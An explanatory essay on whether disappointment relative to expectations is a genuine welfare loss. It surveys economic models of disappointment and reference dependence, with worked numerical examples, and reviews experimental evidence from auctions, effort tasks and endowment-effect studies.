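# Whether expectation-relative disappointment is a genuine welfare loss

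## When something falls short of expectations, what might have been lost?

Expectation-relative disappointment is the dissatisfaction people feel when something turns out worse than they expected, beyond any fault in the thing itself. Economists who model choice, psychologists who study judgement and marketing researchers who measure customer satisfaction all study it but disagree about what it is. Some economists treat it as a real loss to the person. On other accounts, it is a mistake about how good the thing was. The disagreement has practical consequences wherever people act on ratings.

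Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, book the same service from the same firm. They have the same tastes, and the service is worth 6 to each of them, but Ana expected 8 and Ben expected 4. When the firm asks for ratings afterwards, Ana's is well below Ben's. A real firm would see only the two ratings and would have to guess the rest. Because we stipulated that the service is worth the same to both, we can rule out the most ordinary explanation of the gap, that Ana got worse service, but this leaves open what else could explain it.

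The 6 is the *intrinsic utility* of the service, meaning what it is worth to a person apart from any comparison with expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) call this "consumption utility" in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. The *reference point* is the level a person compares the outcome with, here what Ana and Ben each expected. *Gain-loss utility* is the part of utility that comes from doing better or worse than the reference point, and disappointment is its negative part. Under *loss aversion*, a shortfall weighs more than an equal surplus, so Ana's disappointment at getting 2 less than she expected would be stronger than Ben's pleasure at getting 2 more than he expected.

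Economists had more often taken the status quo as the reference point, but Kőszegi and Rabin argue that this fails for things people consume without ever owning. If only the status quo mattered, someone who misses a concert she had expected to attend would feel no differently from someone who never expected to go. Likewise, an employee who expected a $60,000 salary and gets $50,000 would feel it as a large gain on her present wealth, but it seems far more likely that she would feel a loss. They also argue that the reference point adjusts more slowly than beliefs do. A person who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 is not coming will change her forecast at once but still feel the loss five minutes later. Kőszegi and Rabin cite some direct evidence, but they say they adopt expectations as the reference point mainly because doing so reconciles earlier findings and fits intuition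 in many examples.

### Three readings of Ana's rating

Ana may be worse off than Ben. Both received a 6, but Ana had a worse experience because it disappointed her. Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies this if we treat its total utility as a measure of welfare, because they prove that a lower reference point makes a person happier when the outcome is held fixed. On this reading, Ana's loss is real, although inspecting the service would not reveal it.

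Ana may instead have misjudged the service. *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong, 2022) describes a consumer who is unhappy with a new product partly because of the product itself and partly because it fell short of her expectations. A thoughtful consumer will attribute some of her unhappiness to her high hopes, but a less thoughtful one will blame the product for all of it, an error known as misattribution, and conclude that the product is worse than it is. If Ana makes this error, her loss will come mostly in the future, since she may turn down a service that would have been worth 6 to her every time.

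Ana could be both worse off and mistaken. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong assume that disappointment is a real component of the consumer's utility, and that her error is about what caused it. The two readings conflict only on a stricter version of the error view, which holds that Ana's belief about the service is wrong and that no loss of well-being lies behind it.

Or Ana and Ben may differ only in how they use numbers. They feel the same and think equally well of the service, but Ana reserves high marks for exceptional service while Ben gives them for anything competent. To see how common such differences are, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in the replies would reflect differences in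 scale use. They found substantial differences, which were associated with demographic characteristics.

A person's scale can also change over time. The forum post *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* describes someone who rates their life 8 out of 10, then has an experience that convinces them life can be far better than they had thought. They now see their life as an 8 out of 50. Their life is no worse, but their rating on the old ten-point form will drop. The experiences that led Ana to expect an 8 may also have stretched her scale. Someone who has used many excellent services will plausibly both expect more and rate more harshly, and a firm that sees only her rating cannot separate the two effects.

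The way people use rating scales affects some conclusions more than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) replicates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being and tests how they hold up when people do not treat the steps of a scale as equal. The direction of an effect is highly robust to the mild departures from equal steps found in experiments, but the relative size of effects is not reliable. These results concern averages over many respondents, so they offer little help with one Ana and one Ben. They suggest that a firm with thousands of each can be more confident that high expectations lower ratings, if its data show this, than about how large that effect is compared with the effect of, say, a higher price.

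Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong cite a real case similar to the example, from Adhvaryu and colleagues (2020). An organisation in India improved its workers' housing, and some of the workers had heard about the improvements ahead of time. In surveys afterwards, these workers rated their living conditions lower than the uninformed workers did. They may really have been less happy in the new housing, they may have underrated it, or the announcement may have changed what they took a good score to mean. The survey answers alone are consistent with all three explanations.

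Evidence from behaviour can rule out some explanations. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong also cite Backus and colleagues' (2022) finding about new eBay users who unexpectedly lost their first auction. Those who had spent longer in the lead, and so had more reason to expect to win, were more likely to quit the site. Differences in how people use rating scales cannot explain this result, because quitting is not a rating. The users could still have quit because the experience was painful or because they held a mistaken belief about what the site offered.

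### Three things that "utility" can mean

Economists and philosophers use "utility" for at least three things: what explains a person's choices, what the person feels, and what is good for the person. Asking whether disappointment is part of Ana's utility therefore doesn't by itself settle whether it is a welfare loss.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome carries in a decision, from "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain of living through it. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him, although the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility. Anyone who observed only his choices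 would conclude that the shock did not matter to him.

A rating is a judgement made afterwards, which makes it slightly different from both of these. Kahneman and colleagues call this judgement "remembered utility", and it can differ from the experience it is supposed to sum up. One study they describe involved 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute added to these patients' total discomfort, though for many it was less painful than what came before. As a group, they gave the procedure better overall evaluations than the other patients did. So even if Ana uses the rating scale exactly as Ben does, her low mark is evidence, but not proof, of how she felt during the service.

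What is good for Ana is a further question, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that felt pleasure and pain settle it. They confine their argument to situations in which "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion for evaluating outcomes. A later article, *Back to Kahneman*, proposes two conditions for making that judgment: the measurement must capture every relevant aspect of the feeling, and the episode must be fully independent of other episodes with which it might be combined. Its author expects that few outcomes can easily be shown to meet both. Disappointment seems to fit the independence condition poorly, since how the service felt to Ana depends on whatever happened earlier to make her expect 8.

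The dispute over disappointment is about this last sense of the word. One can accept that disappointment feels bad and helps to explain people's choices, and still ask whether Ana's life went worse by the amount of her disappointment. Much of the economic literature does not try to answer this question. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a survey of that literature, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) use "preferences" for models that predict what people do, as opposed to what they would like to do, and note how little welfare is discussed. They close with a reason on each side. If gain-loss utility consists of true feelings of pleasure and pain, it seems natural to count it. Yet fairly trivial changes in an experiment's procedure seem able to make people recode a gain as a loss, or the reverse, and it would be odd for someone's well-being to depend on such changes.

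The second of those reasons seems weaker for Ana than for a laboratory subject, because her 8 was a belief about the world that she held before the service began, and no experimenter's wording produced it. But Kőszegi and Rabin give two other grounds for caution in the conclusion of their paper. People tend to look at each decision in isolation and so overweight gains and losses that would cancel out across decisions. They may also attend too much to losses because they underestimate how quickly they will get used to them. Either habit could make Ana act as though the shortfall affected her welfare more than it did. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) call it a widely recognised and unresolved question whether such preferences are a bias or deserve weight in their own right. The version they published in 2026 still leaves that judgement to the analyst.

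### Forecasts and claims

"Expect" is also ambiguous. When Ana expects an 8, she may be predicting an 8 or thinking that they owe her one.

Basu, in *The Ethics of Expectations*, offers a test for distinguishing two senses of "expect". A teacher can sensibly say that she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will, because she is saying what they should do. It makes no sense to say that you expect rain tomorrow but do not believe it will rain, because that expectation is a prediction. Researchers on customer satisfaction have made similar distinctions. Boulding, Kalra and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality*, model perceived quality as depending on both what customers think *will* happen and what they think *should* happen. *Types of Privacy Expectations* reports a finer division from the consumer literature, into ideal, expected, deserved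 and minimum tolerable performance. If a questionnaire simply asks people what they expected, their answers could refer to any of these.

The distinction changes what Ana may have lost. If she got her 8 by averaging other customers' reviews, she made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong, and any loss comes from her disappointment. If the firm promised her an 8 and charged her for one, she has a complaint about the missing 2 even if she doesn't feel let down, so evidence about her feelings could not settle it. Ben may have forecast a 4 because firms like this one usually treat him badly, and still be entitled to an 8. In that case, he would be pleasantly surprised even though he received less than he was owed.

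An expectation can give someone a claim when somebody else is responsible for it. Brown defends this view for government agencies in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*. If an agency with authority over storm shelters leads residents to believe that it will open them, the residents can hold it to that because it caused the belief. Brown does not extend the argument to private firms, though an advertisement that leads Ana to expect 8 seems closely analogous.

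He also traces an older argument, from Jeremy Bentham, that is based on feeling. When lawmakers decide whether to recognise a customary holding of property, the holder may lose what he had counted on, and the other party may gain what he never expected. Bentham gave extra weight to sparing the holder "the pain of disappointment". This treats disappointment itself as a harm to be weighed, which is the disputed point in Ana's case when no promise is involved. For the rest of the example, her 8 and Ben's 4 are therefore forecasts, unless the text says somebody made a promise.

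### What a system could do with the rating

The firm may not read the ratings itself. It may leave them to a *preference learner*, a system that infers what people value from their choices or ratings and acts on the inference, for instance by deciding which service to offer Ana next. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong already caution policymakers and researchers to account for expectations when they interpret satisfaction surveys, and the same caution applies to software that does the interpreting automatically. Faced with Ana's low mark, such a system has three possible responses:

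- It can respect the disappointment, treating it as part of what matters to Ana and trying to spare her more of it.
- It can correct for the disappointment, estimating what the service was worth to her apart from her expectations and acting on that estimate.
- It can lower her expectations before the next service, so that the same 6 no longer falls short.

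## How do economic models build disappointment into utility?

A preference learner needs some estimate of the size of Ana's disappointment to correct for it. Economists have written formulas for disappointment since the 1980s, mainly to explain how people choose between risky options, and the same formulas can quantify what Ana lost.

Economic models of disappointment all depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, in which each outcome has a fixed utility. In the standard theory, a lottery, meaning any option with an uncertain outcome, is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A service worth 6 therefore gives Ana and Ben 6 each, whatever they expected.

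### Comparing the outcome with the average

Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that someone who wins $10,000 as the top prize in one lottery may be much happier than someone who receives $10,000 as the lowest prize in another. Decision analysts want two consequences to have the same utility exactly when they are equally desirable. If one winner really is happier, the dollar amount alone can't determine the utility.

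Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed a theory in which a person forms an expectation about an uncertain prospect. Disappointment subtracts from the basic utility of a result that is worse than expected, and elation adds to it when the result is better.

Both theories need a single number to represent the expectation. *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) presents a version in which this number is the lottery's average utility and disappointment increases linearly with the shortfall. The original papers did not require this linearity.

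In a lottery with an even chance of 0 or 10, the average prize is 5. If shortfalls from that average count twice as much as surpluses, a winner gets 10 plus 5, or 15, and a loser gets 0 minus twice 5, or −10. The lottery is therefore worth 2.5, half its value under expected utility theory. Someone with these preferences would swap it for a guaranteed 3, and Bell would say that she is paying a premium to avoid possible disappointment. Bell's two prizewinners also get different utility from the same prize. A 10 gives 15 when it is the top prize in this lottery, but 0 when it is the lower prize in an even chance of 10 or 20.

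The models of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden put disappointment directly into the utility formula. In *A Theory of Disappointment*, Chauveau and Nalpas later derived a class of models from axioms instead. They see these models as a theoretical foundation for Loomes and Sugden's work.

### Deriving disappointment from choices

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, had already built a different model on axioms about which lotteries people prefer. He weakened the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both.

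People often break this rule in a pattern economists call the Allais paradox. A person might choose a guaranteed 6 over an 80% chance of 8. Now suppose she has only a one-in-four chance of getting whichever option she picks, and otherwise gets nothing. She is then choosing between a 25% chance of 6 and a 20% chance of 8, and she may well switch to the 8. Disappointment is a natural explanation, because choosing the 6 no longer protects her from it.

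Gul's model adds one parameter to expected utility theory, a coefficient β that is positive for people who are averse to disappointment. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model has a simple equivalent form. The value of a lottery is the number v at which expected elation (the average amount by which outcomes exceed v) equals (1 + β) times expected disappointment (the average amount by which they fall short of it). So v is both the lottery's value and the reference point for judging its outcomes.

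*An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gives a formula that makes v easier to find. The formula is a weighted average in which every outcome at or below v counts 1 + β times. With β = 2, the 0 in our lottery counts three times and the 10 counts once, which gives 10/4, or 2.5. The same β produces the Allais pattern. An 80% chance of 8 is worth about 4.57, less than a certain 6, but after the dilution the chance of 8 is worth about 0.615, more than the 0.6 for the chance of 6.

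Gul's model and the average-based model can both value this lottery at 2.5, but they use different reference points. A loser falls 5 short of the average, but only 2.5 short of Gul's reference point, which is lower because it already allows for the disappointment the lottery might bring.

Bellini and colleagues raise three complaints about Gul's original theory. Gul stated it only for money, although people can be just as disappointed by a medical treatment or a rejected manuscript, and Ana's service is closer to these examples than to a cash prize. The theory also defines a lottery's value only implicitly, as the solution to an equation that economists must solve separately for each lottery. None of Gul's axioms explicitly captures disappointment, so economists had to interpret the formula as representing it afterwards.

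Their replacement axiom is about hedging. Suppose two options are equally good, and we blend each with something that disappoints in the same circumstances as the first option. This doesn't protect the first option from disappointment, but it may protect the second. Someone averse to disappointment should therefore like the second blend at least as much as the first.

### Comparing the outcome with everything expected

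Kőszegi and Rabin take the reference point from what a person believed beforehand. In the simplest case, she expected one definite level r and received x. Kőszegi and Rabin use the following straight-line formula in their applications:

- total utility = x + η(x − r), if x is at least r
- total utility = x + ηλ(x − r), if x is below r

The x on its own is intrinsic utility, and the rest is gain-loss utility. The factor η (eta) sets how much gain-loss utility matters relative to intrinsic utility, and λ (lambda) is the extra weight on losses. Let η be 1 and λ be 2:

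- Ana expected 8, so her total is 6 + 2 × (6 − 8) = 2.
- Ben expected 4, so his total is 6 + (6 − 4) = 8.

The gap between Ana and Ben is 6, as much as the service itself is worth. Ana's disappointment accounts for 4 and Ben's pleasant surprise for 2.

These numbers depend heavily on the parameters, and the ones here are fairly mild. When intrinsic utility is included, a unit of shortfall lowers Ana's utility by 3 and a unit of surplus raises Ben's by 2, so losses weigh one and a half times as much as gains. Kőszegi and Rabin, in their 2007 paper *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, treat a ratio of two to one as the conventional estimate. To reach that ratio with η at 1, λ would have to be 3, and Ana's total would fall to 0. Their general model also allows each further unit of shortfall to hurt less than the one before, which the straight-line version leaves out.

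People often have no definite expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin's model handles this by comparing what a person gets with every outcome she thought possible, weighting each comparison by its probability. Suppose Ana had thought a 4 and a 12 equally likely. Her average expectation is still 8, so the average-based model still gives her a total of 2. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, her 6 is a gain of 2 over the 4 and a loss of 6 from the 12. Because the loss counts double, the two comparisons average −5, and her total is 1.

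Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who gets $50 from a gamble between $0 and $100. She feels relief at avoiding the $0 and regret about the $100, and in their model the regret outweighs the relief. They acknowledge that they know of no evidence on whether it does. In the 2007 paper, they cite an experiment in which people who received $5 from a lottery that could have paid $5 or $9 had both positive and negative emotions. This supports the idea of mixed feelings, but it doesn't show which feeling should weigh more.

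Return to the even chance of 0 or 10, and suppose that the person knows the odds. She could get either amount and compares it with either amount, so there are four combinations, each with a probability of one in four:

| Outcome | Compared with | Gain-loss utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The average of the last column is −2.5. The lottery's intrinsic value is 5, so its total value is 2.5.

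This average could not have been positive. If her beliefs are correct, she is as likely to get 10 and compare it with 0 as she is to get 0 and compare it with 10. The gain and the loss are the same size, but the loss counts for more. The same pairing works for any lottery. For the straight-line formula, Kőszegi and Rabin prove that average gain-loss utility equals −½η(λ − 1) times the average distance between two independent draws from the lottery. For 0 or 10 this distance is 5, which again gives −2.5. The average is zero only if the outcome is certain or if losses weigh no more than gains.

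The average-based model has the same property, because outcomes above and below an average cancel out before the model gives losses extra weight. Individual people can still have a net gain, as the lottery winner does. But Ben could not usually get his surplus of 2 unless his expectations were usually too low.

On the lottery with two outcomes, the models all give 2.5. They differ once we add a middle outcome:

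| Lottery | Intrinsic value | Bell; Loomes and Sugden | Gul (β = 2) | Kőszegi and Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal chances of 0, 5 or 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.78 |

In the average-based model, a 5 from the longer lottery is what the person expected, so it causes no feeling. In Gul's model it is a mild success. In Kőszegi and Rabin's it disappoints on balance, because the pain of missing the 10 outweighs the pleasure of avoiding the 0. Masatlioglu and Raymond prove that someone whose choices fit both Kőszegi and Rabin's model of committed choices and either of the older models must be an expected utility maximiser, with no disappointment. They also warn that experiments with two-outcome lotteries do little to distinguish such models.

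### Expectations that a person helps to create

So far the expectations have come from outside, but what a shopper expects to take home depends partly on what she plans to buy. Kőszegi and Rabin's main example is a shopper looking at shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, η is still 1 and λ is still 2, and she feels gains and losses separately in shoes and in money.

If she knows the price will be $70 and expects to buy, buying gives her 60 − 70 = −10, with no surprises. Going home without the shoes would give her a gain of 70 in money and a loss of 60 in shoes, which counts double, for a total of 70 − 120 = −50. So she buys, although the shoes cost more than they are worth to her. If she instead expects not to buy, going home without them gives her 0. Buying would give her −10, plus 60 for the unexpected shoes, minus 140 for the unexpected spending, for a total of −90, so she doesn't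 buy.

Each expectation leads her to do what she expected. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a *personal equilibrium* if a person will want to carry it out given the expectations it creates. At any known price between $40 and $90, this shopper has at least two personal equilibria, one in which she buys and one in which she doesn't.

Since she can choose her plan, she should pick the best one she will actually follow, which is called a *preferred personal equilibrium*. At $70 she plans not to buy, because buying would give her −10 and not buying gives her 0. At $50 she plans to buy, because that gives her 10. She buys whenever the price is below $60, just as she would if gains and losses didn't matter to her.

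Kőszegi and Rabin prove this in general for the straight-line version of their model. When nothing is uncertain, a person following her preferred personal equilibrium chooses whatever has the highest intrinsic utility. She feels no gain or loss, so her total utility equals her intrinsic utility. If Ana and Ben had both known the service would be a 6, each would have had a total utility of 6. The result doesn't hold for every personal equilibrium. For example, a shopper who expects to pay $70 may go through with the purchase to avoid the feeling of loss.

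Uncertain prices make the shopper worse off. Suppose there is an even chance of a sale at $30, and otherwise the shoes cost $100. At $30 she would buy even if she had planned not to, and at $100 she would refuse even if she had planned to buy. The only plan she can count on following is to buy only if there is a sale. This plan gives her an average of 15 in intrinsic utility, but the uncertainty reduces her gain-loss utility by 15 over the shoes and another 7.5 over the money, for a total of −7.5.

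Never buying would give her 0, but she can't plan on that because she knows she would give in and buy at $30. Kőszegi and Rabin make the same point with an example in which the price is equally likely to be zero or half the shoes' value. If the shopper's loss aversion is strong enough, she would be better off unable to buy the shoes.

Their 2007 paper deals with people who commit early. Suppose our shopper has to decide weeks ahead and is used to her decision by the time she learns the price. Her choice now determines both what she gets and what she compares it with. The best option under these conditions is called a *choice-acclimating personal equilibrium*, and for her it is never to buy. Her preferences have not changed, and she does better only because she can commit in advance.

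Whether she is better off depends on what counts as her welfare. If only intrinsic utility counts, the plan to buy in a sale was worth 15, and she gave that up by committing. Kőszegi and Rabin note that an extra option can lower a person's welfare in their model only if welfare includes gain-loss utility.

When people commit early, some lotteries can also have lower utility than their own worst outcome, so a person might refuse a free lottery ticket. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that such lotteries exist when η is 1 and λ is above 2.

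### What the models leave open

Kőszegi and Rabin assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people correctly predict both the situation they will face and what they will do in it. They describe this as a disciplined first pass, and say that their utility function would work with any other theory of how people form expectations. Ana and Ben's case needs another theory because, if the service is always a 6, her confident 8 and his confident 4 are both mistakes that nobody with rational expectations would make. The totals of 2 and 8 therefore use Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function without assuming rational expectations. The proof that average gain-loss utility can't be positive doesn't apply to people who are systematically wrong.

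The models also don't specify which of a person's past beliefs matter. Kőszegi and Rabin's reference point is what she believed between first focusing on a decision and shortly before the outcome, but they don't say how long a new belief takes to become the reference point. Suppose Ana had learned an hour before the service that it would only be a 6. If that belief had become her reference point by then, she would have no disappointment and a total of 6. Otherwise, her total would still be 2.

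The starting point also matters in the shoe shopper's case. If she had been thinking about the shoes for weeks, uncertainty about their price would shape her preferences. If she first noticed them in the shop at $30, she would compare buying at that price with not buying, and buy them. Kőszegi and Rabin say that deciding when a person first focused on a choice takes judgement. In another of their models, bad news about the future hurts at once, so the timing of beliefs matters even more.

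Modellers must also judge which gains can offset which losses. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2004 working paper, a diner choosing from forty dishes may feel no loss if she eats any of the twenty Chinese dishes she had thought possible, some loss if she has an Italian meal, and a significant loss if she goes to the movies instead. Services raise the same problem. Suppose Ana had expected 4 from the staff's skill and 2 from their courtesy, and received 3 from each. If she compares totals, she got the 6 she expected, but if she compares each part separately, the loss in skill outweighs the gain in courtesy and she is disappointed by 1 on balance.

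The models also leave open the largest question, which is whether the extra term measures welfare or only describes behaviour. Bell presents his model as prescriptive, meaning that a decision maker *should* take her likely disappointment into account. Gul's axioms are about preferences between lotteries. We could rescale the parts of the equation that represents those preferences without changing how it ranks any two lotteries, so we can't infer from the parts alone how anyone feels. For example, the equation keeps the full utility of an outcome below the reference point and scales down an outcome above it. With β = 2, Ana gets 6 and Ben gets about 4.67, but this doesn't mean that Ben is worse off for having been pleasantly surprised.

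A result from Masatlioglu and Raymond makes the problem more serious for Kőszegi and Rabin's model. They assume that people commit to a choice early, that the straight-line formula holds, and that λ is at most 2 when η is 1. Someone who felt no disappointment but misjudged the odds in a particular way could make exactly the same choices as these people. For example, the even chance of 0 or 10 was worth 2.5 in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, and it would also be worth 2.5 to someone who treated the chance of winning as one in four. A person who values the lottery at 2.5 may be avoiding a real pain or may just be pessimistic, and we can't tell which from this kind of choice.

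Surprises can help distinguish these explanations. Someone who only misjudges odds should make the same choice regardless of what she had expected, but in Kőszegi and Rabin's model her choice depends on her earlier expectations. For example, suppose a person faces an even chance of losing $100 and can insure against it for $55. In the model, she would turn down the insurance if she had expected to lose nothing, but would buy it if she had already planned to pay the $55, because paying would not feel like a loss and she would strongly dislike the gamble.

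Even choices like these would show only how much weight people give to disappointment when they decide. Since people may give it the wrong weight, Kőszegi and Rabin are more hesitant about their model's implications for welfare than about its predictions of behaviour. They conclude that the right measure of welfare is probably closer to intrinsic utility than their formula implies. That would put Ana between 2 and 6, and Ben between 6 and 8.

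## Do feelings and choices depend on what people expected?

Ana's total of 2 and Ben's total of 8 rest on the assumption that people compare what they get with what they expected. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people how they feel about outcomes, recording what people do after an unexpected loss, and changing people's expectations in a laboratory to see whether their choices change. The findings on feelings are mostly consistent, but the laboratory experiments on choice often contradict each other, and economists still disagree about how much expectations determine the reference point.

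### How people feel after a surprise

*Decision Affect Theory* (Mellers and colleagues, 1997) asked people to rate how they felt about the results of gambles. Wins felt better and losses felt worse when they had been unlikely. Feelings also depended on what the person would have received if the gamble had gone the other way. Each participant rated many outcomes on the same scale, so differences in how people use scales can't explain the pattern, as they could if each rating came from a different person.

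In *When Less Is More*, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) showed observers footage of medallists at the 1992 Summer Olympics and asked how happy the athletes looked. On average, bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists. The researchers attributed this to silver medallists thinking about the gold they nearly won, while bronze medallists think about how close they came to having no medal.

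McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005) re-examined this finding in *Expectations and Emotions of Olympic Athletes* and argued that the athletes' prior expectations also mattered. A favourite who comes second has done worse than she expected, while an outsider who comes third has done better. If more of the silver medallists in the footage were disappointed favourites, their expectations could explain their expressions without any thoughts of a near miss. Ana's case is closer to this explanation, because she expected an 8 but never came close to getting one.

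Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being*, asked people playing a gambling game to report their happiness every few rounds, first in a laboratory and then, in much larger numbers, through a phone app. Total winnings predicted their happiness poorly. Their recent expectations, combined with their recent *prediction errors* (the differences between what they got and what they could have expected to get), predicted it better. The influence of each round faded over later rounds. If disappointment with a service fades just as quickly, Ana could feel it sharply and still lose little over a day.

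### What people do after an unexpected loss

Economists have looked for effects on behaviour because reported feelings might have no consequences. In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2011) compared family violence with the results of the local professional football team, using betting markets to measure how likely each result had seemed beforehand. A loss by the home team contributed to violence only when it was unexpected. An expected loss counts the same in the league table, so the result alone can't explain the difference. The betting odds are a stand-in for what the people involved expected, since nobody asked them.

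In *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, the working-paper version of the eBay research mentioned earlier, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017) adapted this approach to a market. They studied 23,439 new users whose first bid was in an auction with a "Buy It Now" price. Another buyer can end such an auction immediately by paying the listed price, which gives the leading bidder no chance to respond. In the auction records, a bidder's chance of winning rises with her time in the lead, but everyone who loses in this way gets nothing.

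The study measured whether the losing bidder took part in another auction within a year, and 28% did not. Each additional day in the lead raised the probability of not returning by 7.3 percentage points, or by 6.4 points with controls for the bid, the auction, the timing, and the bidder's earlier activity on the site and demographic characteristics. An extra day is a large change, because half the bidders had led for six hours or less.

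Perhaps these bidders left because they were annoyed at having wasted their time. To check, Backus and colleagues looked at new users who lost after being outbid with more than 12 hours remaining. These users had also spent time in the lead, but they had time to bid again or get used to losing. The estimated effect of an extra day in the lead ranged from a rise of 1.3 points to a fall of 1.1 points, depending on the controls, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero with all the controls included. This is good evidence against the wasted-time explanation. However, users who chose not to raise their bids had also decided that the item wasn't worth the price, and that decision may itself have made losing easier to accept.

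This comparison also bears on the dispute about the medallists. All the losing bidders could imagine having won, so imagined alternatives alone would not explain why they behaved so differently. Backus and colleagues suggest that an imagined alternative matters more when the person thought it probable.

### Working for a payment that may not arrive

Researchers can set expectations directly in a laboratory, whereas field studies have to infer them from odds or auction times. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, asked students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a task the researchers chose because it was boring and pointless. The students could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they liked. Each correct table added 20 cents to their earnings, but they had only a 50% chance of being paid those earnings. Otherwise they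 would get a fixed payment. This was 3 euros for 60 of the students and 7 euros for another 60. Before starting, each student chose a sealed envelope that determined whether she would get her earnings or the fixed payment.

The fixed payment doesn't change what a student gets for counting one more table, so in the standard economic model it shouldn't affect when she stops. But it does matter if she compares what she receives with what the other envelope would have paid. If she stops at 5 euros when the fixed payment is 7, she risks getting 5 when she could have had 7. If she continues until she has earned exactly 7, both envelopes pay the same and neither can disappoint her. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η at 1 and λ at 2, another table is worth 15 cents to her while her earnings are below the fixed payment and only 5 cents once they are above it. Without gain-loss utility, it would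 always be worth 10 cents.

The students' choices fit these predictions. On average, the 3-euro group stopped at 7.37 euros and the 7-euro group stopped at 9.22 euros. The most common stopping point in each group was the fixed payment. In the 3-euro group, 15% stopped at 3 euros, compared with 1.7% of the 7-euro group. At 7 euros, 16.7% of the 7-euro group stopped, compared with 3.3% of the 3-euro group.

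Students might have stopped at 3 euros because the number 3 stuck in their minds. Abeler and colleagues tested this with a version in which the cards read "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". Nobody saw the number 3, but earning 3 euros would still make the two envelopes equal, and 13.3% stopped there. In another version, students always kept their earnings and had an even chance of an extra 3 euros. They saw the number 3 as often as the original group did, but stopping at 3 euros could no longer prevent disappointment. Only 3.3% stopped there.

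Later research makes the finding look less secure. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, notes that a much larger replication by Camerer and colleagues (2016) gave it only weak support. In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017), Gneezy, Goette and colleagues varied the design by replacing the fixed payment with a lottery. Models based on expectations predict that effort moves in one direction as expectations rise, but in these experiments it moved up and down.

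### Keeping or swapping a mug

Other experiments are about the endowment effect, people's tendency to prefer an object they have been given to an equally good alternative. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that someone given a mug expects to keep it, so parting with it feels like a loss. If they are right, the effect should weaken when people expect to be able to swap.

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, tested whether expectations affect choices by giving people a mug and telling them they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to exchange it for a pen. Among the 45 participants, 77% of those with a 10% chance wanted to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. Participants chose between objects, and none reported feeling disappointed. The 34-point gap is large, but the sample was small.

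In an earlier version with 63 people, the pattern was reversed. Only 38% of those with a low chance of swapping chose to keep the mug, against 71% of those with a high chance. In that version, the researchers hadn't told participants that a coin toss had decided their odds, so those who learned they would probably have to keep the mug may have suspected it was the worse object. This explanation is plausible, but Heffetz reports that Ericson and Fuster came to regard the effect as fragile because the reversal was so large.

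Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, tested essentially the same prediction with 560 people over three experiments. Participants tossed a coin to get either a mug or a pen, then learned they had a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to exchange it. In the experiment closest to Ericson and Fuster's, owning an object made people 31 percentage points more likely to choose it when they would probably be able to exchange it, and only 11 points more likely when they would probably have to keep it. This difference was the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant. The results were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as Ericson and Fuster's 34 points.

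They did not rule out every version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. If people always follow the best plan available to them, stronger expectations of keeping an object should never weaken the endowment effect, and at some odds should strengthen it. But the model also allows people to follow other plans that are consistent with their expectations, as the shopper does when she pays $70 for shoes because she had expected to buy them. A finding of no difference is possible under that looser version, which makes the model harder to refute.

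Heffetz later proposed that a belief has to "sink in" before it becomes a reference point. Participants in his earlier experiments had passed a quiz on the odds, but knowing that a chance is one in six may differ from being used to it. In two new experiments with 480 people, some participants rolled a die 18 times and coloured in a square after each roll, to see how often a one-in-six event occurred. Choices between objects then moved closer to the theory's predictions. When he added a similar exercise to the counting task, in experiments with 127 and 120 people, the results did not change significantly.

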